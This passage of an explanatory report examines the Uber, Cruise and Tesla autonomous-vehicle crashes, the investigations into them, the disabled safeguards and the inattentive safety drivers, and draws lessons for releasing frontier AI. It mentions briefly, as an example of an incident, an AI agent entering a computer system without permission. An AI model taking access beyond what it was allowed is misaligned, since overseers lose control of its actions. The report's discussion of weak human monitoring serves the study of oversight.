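# What autonomous vehicle crash investigations teach about deploying frontier AI

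## What happened in the main crashes, and who investigated them?

Autonomous vehicles are cars whose computers do some or all of the driving. Companies have run them on American public roads for more than a decade, and a few of the crashes killed or badly hurt someone. After the worst crashes, federal agencies, state regulators and hired lawyers examined the cars' data and the companies' internal records, then published much of what they found. Companies that build large AI models now face related decisions about when to release an imperfect system to the public, who should monitor it, and what to disclose when it does harm. The crash reports document in detail how such decisions went wrong, though no single investigator saw everything.

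### Who or what is driving

People use "self-driving" for two different arrangements. A driver assistance system steers, brakes or warns while a human driver stays responsible for the car. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, at least on some roads and in some conditions. The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, with Levels 0 to 2 counting as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, is a Level 2 system. The system Uber tested in Arizona was meant to reach Level 4, at which a car needs no human help on the routes it knows. Brand names obscure this distinction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, raised this problem in its report on Uber's fatal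 crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Developers expect a system under test to fail sometimes, so they put a safety driver, whom the NTSB calls a "vehicle operator", at the wheel. Uber's procedures required this person to watch the road and the system, with hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The safety driver also logged unusual events on a tablet. In Tempe, Uber employed 254 safety drivers for 40 test cars.

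By 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes the support Cruise used instead of a safety driver. Contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles away, could connect to a car's cameras and microphones and help, but no one supervised the car remotely all the time. A second team in San Francisco recovered stranded vehicles. In the crash that ended the service, the remote staff connected only after the car had begun the movement that did much of the damage.

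### The crashes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The automated driving system had been in control for about 19 minutes. According to the NTSB, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its design ruled out hard braking once a collision was unavoidable. The safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

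On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi ran over the woman, stopped for a fraction of a second, misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging when they briefed state and federal regulators the next day, and on 24 October California suspended the company's permit for driverless operation. Cruise halted its service, its chief executive left, and the company later cut 24% of its workforce.

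Tesla's Autopilot crashes involved ordinary owners using driver assistance in their own cars. In one of the best-documented crashes, on 23 March 2018, a Model X steered itself out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) compares that crash with three others: two in Florida in which Teslas struck semitrailers, and one in California in which a Tesla struck a fire truck. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, reviewed 956 reported crashes and judged 467 relevant, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had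 time to respond to. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal.

### What the NTSB can find out, and what it cannot order

Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could criticise the department's safety rules. It is a small agency, with a five-member board and about 420 staff according to *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, an August 2016 briefing by the Congressional Research Service. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country but chooses which highway crashes to investigate. Once it has taken a case, the U.S. Code lets its staff enter the property where the accident happened and inspect any related record.

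Much of the technical evidence still comes from the company involved. Under the NTSB's party process, manufacturers and operators provide engineers for the fact-finding, while NTSB staff write the analysis. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave investigators a full set of driving data and a playback of what the sensors had registered, which they used to build their second-by-second timeline. The Congressional Research Service saw a risk in this arrangement because the companies that hold the only expertise also have an interest in the outcome.

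The main product of an investigation is a statement of probable cause. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors. Three were Uber's: poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of its safety drivers, and no adequate remedy for their drifting attention. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other two factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Most of what other companies could use is in the contributing factors, so a reader who stops at the driver's phone will miss it.

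The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. It can recommend changes but not order them. After the Tempe crash it made six recommendations: two each to NHTSA and Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and one to Uber. Agencies inside the Department of Transportation must answer a recommendation within 90 days but may reject it. Companies can ignore one entirely, and Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had never replied to a recommendation the board had sent it two years before. Still, according to the Congressional Research Service, about 82% of the board's recommendations had historically led to improvements the board found acceptable.

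### Regulators, states and prosecutors

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles and can act when it finds a defect, while the states govern how people operate vehicles on their roads. At the time of the Tempe report, NHTSA had no standards for automated driving and asked developers only for a voluntary safety self-assessment. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California.

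In practice, NHTSA is strong at gathering information and overseeing recalls. Its Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. In the Autopilot case, it formally asked Tesla and rival carmakers for engineering details, field data and their methods of evaluating crashes. A recall is the formal remedy for a safety defect, and for these cars it is often a software update. According to NHTSA, Cruise's recall of November 2023 affected 950 vehicles and concerned how the car behaves after a collision. Tesla's recall a month later covered 2,031,220 vehicles. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that all but about 24,000 of those cars had received the update by January 2026.

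The agency can then open what it calls a recall query to check whether a remedy was good enough. It opened one on Tesla's update in April 2024. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), it opened another on 9 November 2026 to check whether a software update had stopped robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, from passing school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms.

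Because NHTSA collects reports from whole fleets, it can find patterns that no study of a single crash would reveal, but its Autopilot review is poor evidence of how often an Autopilot trip ends in a crash. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla mostly receives data on a crash only when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and that airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that police report. NHTSA staff found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had missed. The quality of the evidence also varied within the 956 cases. For 446 of them, investigators could examine video, data recorders and logs in depth. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, with video and logs for some. They could not reach a verdict in 131 cases. The review is still good evidence that driver inattention was a recurring problem.

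States decide who may operate on their roads, and their rules differ widely. In California, Cruise needed permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to drive without a safety driver, and separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. In 2018, Arizona did not require companies to apply if they tested with a person in the car, so nobody in the state government had reviewed Uber's plans. The state could still shut the programme down, and the governor did so eight days after the crash.

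Criminal cases determine only whether a particular person or company broke the law. Arizona prosecutors charged the Tempe safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and brought no charges against Uber. After the San Francisco crash, the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission both opened inquiries. Cruise's list of the agencies looking into its conduct included both but not the NTSB.

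### The reviews that Cruise paid for

The fullest public accounts of the San Francisco crash therefore come from two firms that Cruise hired. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the Public Utilities Commission as a single document, with parts of Exponent's report blacked out.

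Quinn Emanuel started work on 25 October 2023, the day after the DMV's suspension order. Its lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, which gave them more access to internal messages than outsiders normally get. They did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had withheld information from them. A forensic search did not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. The firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and the legal scholar Smith (2024) noted that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors' own.

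Exponent's engineers inspected the car, studied its recorded data and met Cruise's engineers many times. They relied on material from Cruise and said they could not guarantee it was complete or accurate. Exponent wrote in its summary that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But the report was detailed enough for an outside expert to challenge this. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded from its figures that a car that braked the moment she entered its lane would have stopped in time.

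Neither firm assessed whether Cruise was run safely. Quinn Emanuel left the company's safety processes to people with engineering expertise, and Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its review. In the other of the two best-known cases, an independent agency studied Uber's safety organisation and found it inadequate. The published reviews of Cruise provide strong evidence about how one car behaved and how the company communicated with regulators over a few weeks, but much weaker evidence about how it managed risk before the crash.

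### Releases, safeguards and incidents in AI

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and code on request, and a model with access to tools such as a web browser can also work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Developers usually release a new model in stages. The teams that trained it first test it as a research model. The developer then lets its wider staff use it, often on the company's own code and systems, so the model can do damage before any customer uses it. Selected outside testers may get access next, and then the public, through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and nobody can reliably take those back. Each step is a release decision, and so is a later choice to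 give the model wider powers or to withdraw it.

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to keep a model from causing harm or being used to cause it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. They can also restrict which files and networks an agent can reach, monitor its actions, or require a person to approve certain steps. An incident is an event in which a model, or someone using it, causes harm or gets past a safeguard. An agent that enters a computer system without permission has caused an incident even if it changes nothing there. The only trace of an AI incident may be in the developer's own logs, whereas a car crash leaves wreckage and often a police report.

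## Why did the cars' own emergency responses fail?

The Uber test car and the Cruise robotaxi both carried software meant to handle an emergency. Both cars followed rules their engineers had written, and those rules explain most of why the emergency responses failed. According to the NTSB, Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the Tempe trip. The Exponent analysis that Cruise filed found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash.

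### How Uber's software lost track of the pedestrian

The Tempe car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their readings, tracked each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted the object's next movement largely from that label. It normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, treated it as stationary and counted it as an obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path.

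The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that one of them was crossing the road, but only from her measured movement, and only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian. This prediction was fragile because whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, even if the object was a person who had been walking for several seconds.

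The NTSB's timeline shows the effect:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
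| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; suppression ends, alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver takes the wheel |

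The woman was walking from the car's left to its right. For about four seconds, the software alternated between predicting that she would stay where she was and that she would travel up the road with the traffic. Neither prediction had her entering the car's lane. Even when the software kept the same label for her long enough to build up some history of her movement, it combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted a path along the left lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but three tenths of a second later that was no longer possible.

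The speeds fall in the last rows because the car was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction, not because it was responding to her.

Uber could have foreseen someone crossing there. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they had met jaywalkers while testing. Their training even included motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, but the software had no goal for jaywalkers. The NTSB accepted that identifying objects is hard for any such system, but criticised the lack of further safeguards for when identification failed.

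This part of the record is strong. Investigators found that Uber's data on the car's movements matched the data from Volvo's own recorders. The labels and predictions exist only in Uber's data, but Uber had little apparent reason to invent them because they make the company look bad.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or to increase its deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). The first threshold is 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity, or 0.71 g. The second is a limit on what engineers call jerk, which passengers feel as the abruptness of a stop. Tempe police found that the car could brake harder than 0.71 g, averaging 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

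When the software recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the safety driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the second began. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision afterwards, the car braked up to those limits. If not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

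The car could therefore brake its hardest in moderately dangerous situations but not in the most dangerous ones. In Tempe, the suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then no permitted braking could prevent the collision, so the software sounded its alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The data do not show whether the slowdown had started when the driver grabbed the wheel.

According to the NTSB's final report, Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and put conditions on its own system's. Early reports were less exact. METRO Magazine, summarising the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, which suggests that the car had no emergency braking at all.

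Uber used action suppression because it worried that the software would detect hazards that did not exist and make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is unpleasant to ride in, and the driver behind may not stop in time. In the roughly 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's fleet had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the back of the test car. These figures do not show that needless braking caused any of the 25, but they do show that the engineers were used to seeing rear-end crashes.

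Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, in which two anonymous people at Uber said the company had "tuned" emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. This second-hand account is weaker evidence of how Uber handled the trade-off. It is consistent with the documented rule that an "other" object counted only once it was directly in the way, but the rule does not confirm it.

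The NTSB wrote that action suppression, a momentary delay in the car's response, may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, since errors are to be expected. It objected to combining that delay with a design that would not brake solely to make a crash less severe. Uber intended the safety driver to be the backup for both. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from a working group that included one representative each from Uber and Volvo, describes the driver as the primary countermeasure in an emergency.

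That makes the missing alert hard to defend, though an alert at 1.2 seconds would probably not have saved the pedestrian. Research that Exponent cites in its Cruise analysis found that drivers take roughly 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, before the brakes take effect. Even for a hazard the driver expects, the figure is 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. The deeper fault was leaving the last second to a person, when only the computer could have reacted quickly enough to use it.

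### How much would earlier braking have helped?

The NTSB's table has enough data to estimate what the brakes could have done in the final 1.2 seconds. The figures in this subsection are this report's estimates, not the NTSB's.

At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres from the point of impact (the calculation uses 22.2). If braking had begun at that moment, with no delay in the brakes themselves, and deceleration had risen to Uber's limit of 7 m/s², the result would have depended heavily on how fast it could build up.

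With no jerk limit, the car brakes at the full 7 m/s² over the whole 22.2 metres and hits the pedestrian at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.2), or about 7.9 metres per second. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, the value Uber adopted after the crash, the brakes take 0.35 seconds to reach full force. The car covers 6.6 metres in that time and brakes at full force for the remaining 15.6. With the old limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach full force, but the car reaches the pedestrian after only 1.23 seconds.

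| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph (recorded) |
| Up to 7 m/s², old jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², later jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², no jerk limit | About 18 mph |

Real brakes take a moment to respond, which would raise these speeds. The estimate also ignores two things that would have helped the woman. The car was already slowing a little for its turn, and a slower car would have given her time to walk further across. The estimate is good enough for comparing the rules with one another, but not for determining whether she would have lived.

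On these figures, removing only the one-second delay, which accounts of the crash tend to emphasise, would have changed very little. The rule against braking just to soften a crash would still have applied, because stopping in 22 metres takes a steady deceleration of about 0.86 g. That was more than Uber allowed, though less than the road and tyres could provide. If Uber had dropped that rule too, the old jerk limit would still have left an impact at about 35 mph. The brakes could make a large difference only with all the restrictions removed, since a car at 18 mph has about a fifth of the energy it has at 39 mph.

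Braking within the old limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its cruising speed, and it had that much room until roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software labelled the woman a bicycle heading up the left lane. If it had predicted her path correctly then, the car could have stopped without any emergency procedure.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

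The Volvo came from the factory with City Safety, a collision warning and automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety worked when a person drove the car, but an arrangement that Volvo had made possible switched it off automatically when Uber's software took over, so the public lost this protection during tests.

Uber and Volvo gave investigators the same two technical reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to prioritize if Uber's software and Volvo's emergency braking both sent one. These were real engineering problems, but the companies solved both before testing resumed nine months after the crash.

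Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of the approach. Engineers varied the woman's walking speed and crossing angle, but in every version she walked in a straight line at a constant pace. The simulated system identified her as a collision risk from 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. If the driver did nothing, the car still slowed enough in 17 of the 20 versions for her to walk clear of its path, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

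These results probably overstate how well the system would have worked. Volvo was testing its own product, and its model assumed ideal sensors, whereas the actual crash was largely due to imperfect sensing at night. The NTSB says City Safety could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian at speeds up to 43 mph, but the Tempe car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated brakes came on. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. According to the NTSB, City Safety could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, and subtracting either from about 44 mph leaves more than 10 mph.

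Two sets of outside tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, re-created the crash on a closed course, using the same model and year of Volvo, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP had tested a Volvo saloon with the same generation of equipment, and that car avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded cautiously that the factory systems might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it does not justify treating 17 in 20 as a probability.

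The comparison with Uber's braking is firmer because it rests on how the two systems worked rather than on a simulation. Unlike Uber's system, Volvo's would brake to make a crash less severe. It would also have warned the driver seconds before impact, while Uber's alert came only 0.2 seconds before. The NTSB concluded that Uber had switched off the factory systems "without replacing their full capabilities", and that Uber's far more elaborate system was in some respects worse at avoiding a collision than Volvo's.

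### Why the robotaxi moved off again

Cruise's software did better than Uber's in one respect. When it lost track of the pedestrian, it still treated the unidentified object in front of the car as a possible person and braked. It then chose the wrong way to stop, which caused the car to drag the pedestrian.

The robotaxi tracked the woman steadily until the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. It tracked her only intermittently as the Nissan carried her along and then threw her off. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. It sent its first steering and braking commands a quarter of a second before impact, which slowed it from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

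After a collision, Cruise's software chose between stopping procedures partly according to which side of the car had been hit, which it worked out from the latest tracking data. In the last moments, the car's body had hidden most of the woman from the relevant lidar sensors, leaving only a raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, in view. The resulting position was wrong, so the software recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had struck her and the left front wheel had then run over her.

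The car was designed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane, out of traffic, after a side impact. It wrongly followed the side-impact procedure. It might still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, began moving again 0.05 seconds later, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

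According to Exponent, the root cause of this movement was that the car mistook the collision for a side impact, and the map error contributed. The software had also failed to keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the collision. Cruise's rules treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person, so in effect the car pulled over under rules that already assumed it had hit somebody.

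Cruise gave the same explanation in its recall notice, published by NHTSA: the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over instead of remaining stationary. According to Cruise's description in NHTSA's investigation summary, the defect could recur after a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Both accounts come from Cruise, so they do not independently confirm Exponent's. But Cruise was admitting a defect in its own product, and nothing in the published evidence contradicts its account.

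The car stopped dragging the woman because of a check designed for another purpose. Her body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software registered this mismatch as a malfunction 5.8 seconds after the impact and stopped the car, which took another three seconds. Otherwise, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

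### Koopman's case for waiting

Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise could have avoided the dragging entirely by requiring the car to stay still after hitting a pedestrian until a remote staff member confirmed that it could move. The robotaxi did request help, but it did not wait for the remote staff, who connected within about five seconds of the impact.

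This argument is persuasive because it requires little new technology. The car needed a rule for any collision that might have involved a person, and its software already treated this one as having involved one. It could have followed that rule without locating the woman, recognising her legs or reading the map correctly. Exponent itself wrote that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

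It is not certain what the remote staff would have decided. They had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps, yet their centre reported the event as a minor collision. A worker under pressure to clear the lane might have approved the manoeuvre. But the car would have had to stay where it was until someone approved the move, and people at the scene could have intervened in that time. City emergency crews arrived within eight minutes and asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

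A robotaxi that waits in its lane blocks traffic and sometimes fire engines. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier blockages may have led Cruise to prefer pulling over, but this is a guess, since the published part of Exponent's report does not give a reason. Whatever the reason, he also objects to the underlying concept. Engineers call a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash a "minimal risk condition", and Cruise's car pulled over to reach a better one, away from moving traffic. The term is too strong, because leaving the lane lowers the risk of being hit from behind but endangers anyone who may be under the car.

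Koopman also disputes that the first impact was simply bad luck. While the woman was walking through the robotaxi's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software then tracked the Nissan and the woman on converging paths for almost two seconds before they collided, but it could not consider a collision between two other road users. Cruise employees later called the scenario unrealistic. Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a pedestrian could be knocked into the next lane. He argues that a developer who cannot predict where she will land can still make the car slow down when such a collision looks likely nearby.

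Koopman also finds Exponent's standard of comparison inconsistent. The report in effect credits the car with a machine's precision when it accelerates towards a pedestrian, but compares its late braking with that of a human driver, who would probably not have avoided her either. Yet a car that braked at once would have stopped in time, and fast reactions are one of the main advantages that the industry claims for automated driving. Koopman concedes that some delay is unavoidable in a real system. Cruise's engineers, like Uber's, had to balance braking quickly against braking unnecessarily. A somewhat faster response would probably have reduced the pedestrian's injuries without preventing the impact.

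He worked from the two reports Cruise commissioned and did not examine the car or its data, so his account of the sequence is only as reliable as Exponent's. His recommendation to wait is better supported, because it follows from facts that Exponent and Cruise both accept.

### The weakness the two designs shared

In both crashes, the developer had removed a protection or made it conditional without adding an equally capable replacement. In Tempe, where the car did too little, Uber had removed Volvo's emergency braking and allowed its own only when it would prevent a crash entirely. In San Francisco, where the car did too much, Cruise had removed the safety driver, and whether the car stayed still after hitting a person depended on where the software estimated the impact had been. The remote staff who were supposed to help could not hold the car in place before it moved.

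This is close to an official finding in the Uber case. The NTSB added that the effect of removing one layer of protection depends on which others remain, so it did not treat switching off a safeguard as always wrong. No investigating agency has published an equivalent conclusion about Cruise. That conclusion is a good inference from the facts Exponent reported and Koopman's reading of them, but it carries less authority.

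In both cars the conditions also depended on the information that had gone wrong. Uber's emergency braking waited for a prediction from the software that had misread the woman's path for four seconds. Cruise's choice of stopping procedure relied on tracking that had lost the pedestrian before the impact. A safeguard that relies on the same information as the system it backs up is likely to fail when that system does. The wheel-speed check that finally stopped the robotaxi did not depend on tracking the pedestrian. Volvo's braking was also independent, because it used its own radar and camera, but it was off in the Tempe car. The only independent check left there was the safety driver, who was looking at her phone.

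## Why did the people watching the cars not step in?

The Tempe safety driver had a clear view of the pedestrian for the last 5.6 seconds before impact but looked at the road for only about one second of that time. Drivers in several Tesla crashes also missed hazards in plain sight, although they were risking their own lives. The Tempe driver's phone is only part of the explanation. Uber had also left one person to monitor an automated car, a job people do badly, and seldom checked how she was doing it.

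### What the Tempe safety driver was doing

NTSB staff timed the driver's glances using video from a camera that faced her in Uber's car. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes that night, and she spent nearly 11 of those minutes (34%) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of road where the crash happened one lap later. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final one began six seconds before impact and lasted five.

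Before the drive, the camera filmed her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it in the console, out of view. Tempe police obtained streaming records showing that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she had last used it about 19 minutes before the crash. No camera recorded the phone's screen, but her gaze, the phone's position and the streaming records together strongly suggest that she was watching the show.

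The NTSB ruled out fatigue and inexperience. The operator had had time to sleep for seven hours, had been driving for about 45 minutes, and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Nobody tested her for alcohol or drugs, although Uber's policy required a test after a crash. A police specialist who examined her at the scene found no grounds for a test.

About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the automated system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. When the system later failed, it gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, so she had to notice the failure herself.

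### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer who stood with a bicycle near the pedestrian's path. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The officer was easier to spot than the pedestrian had been, because the driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. The NTSB found that the street was much brighter than it looks in the car's video.

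The more useful calculation starts 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a bend and the woman had just entered the left-hand through lane. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped short of her. That limit is probably too strict, because the board seems to have subtracted the car's stopping time, 2.1 seconds, from the time remaining, and a car covers less ground while braking than it does at a steady speed. At 44 mph and the 0.92 g that police measured, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. On that basis, a driver could have braked as late as 2.8 seconds after the bend and still stopped in time.

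By the reaction times Exponent cited, the safety driver had ample time to respond to an expected hazard, and Uber's training had covered jaywalkers. An attentive driver would therefore probably have stopped in time, or at least hit the woman at a much lower speed, which is close to what the NTSB concluded.

### How Uber supervised its safety drivers

When this driver began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road. The other, the "event tagger", sat alongside with a laptop, monitoring the car's planned path and noting anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. It told investigators that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change let it run more cars.

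The tablet made tagging easier, but the NTSB found that the person left in the car had more to do than before, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. The second person had also been an extra pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver of what the job was. Uber encouraged safety drivers to report colleagues who broke the rules, but once it merged the two jobs, there was no colleague in the car to see a violation, an effect the board did not spell out. And because tagging required an occasional look down at the console, it gave drivers an innocent explanation for such looks, and this driver offered it.

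That left the cabin video, which Uber said its managers spot-checked at random. Uber could not document how often they did this, and acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of wrongdoing. Supervisors said they rarely watched it. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

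The checks that Uber did make should have worried it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used the video to identify 18 safety drivers who had broken its phone rule. Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing, so we can't calculate a violation rate. But 18 is probably an undercount, because Uber checked rarely and mostly after a tip. Its policy was to dismiss drivers who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine.

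### Why attention fades

Automation complacency is a decline in attention while a person monitors a system that seldom fails. Someone who steers a car by hand and looks away for a few seconds will drift out of the lane, so the task forces their eyes back to the road. A safety driver who looks away from an automated car that is working well usually suffers no consequence. Each uneventful trip makes the next glance away seem safer, and this effect can build over 73 laps of one route.

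The NTSB based its account on decades of research into industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. In this research, people were consistently worse at catching failures when failures were rare. Improving the automation therefore makes the person monitoring it less reliable. Anyone asked to approve a long series of an AI agent's actions faces the same problem.

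In a study the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulator by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and asked them to catch the faults it missed. The volunteers caught far fewer when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but this difference disappeared when watching the engines was their only task. The board likewise reports that complacency is lower in simple tasks. If that result carries over to test cars, it was a mistake to give the person watching the road a second job, however easy the tablet was to use.

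Fatigue over a long shift can also make people miss hazards, but it does not explain the Tempe crash. Since Mackworth's experiments with radar-like displays in the 1940s, psychologists have known that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within about half an hour. Uber let its safety drivers drive for up to ten hours and required a break only after four and a half, which looks like poor policy for a job that consists of watching. But the Tempe driver's 26.5-second look down came about a quarter of an hour into the drive on public roads, and the show was already playing when the car left the depot. She had apparently decided beforehand that the car did not need her full attention.

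The board called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This inference is reasonable, but nobody could test it because there was no comparable record of her behaviour when she drove by hand. Moray and Inagaki (2000), whom the board also cites, warned against diagnosing complacency simply because someone missed a failure. A person who checks a system as often as its reliability warrants will still miss some failures, so the diagnosis needs a standard for how often to look. In Tempe, looking down for 26.5 seconds was far too long by any reasonable standard, because a pedestrian can step into a car's path within a few seconds.

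### Why a phone rule was not enough

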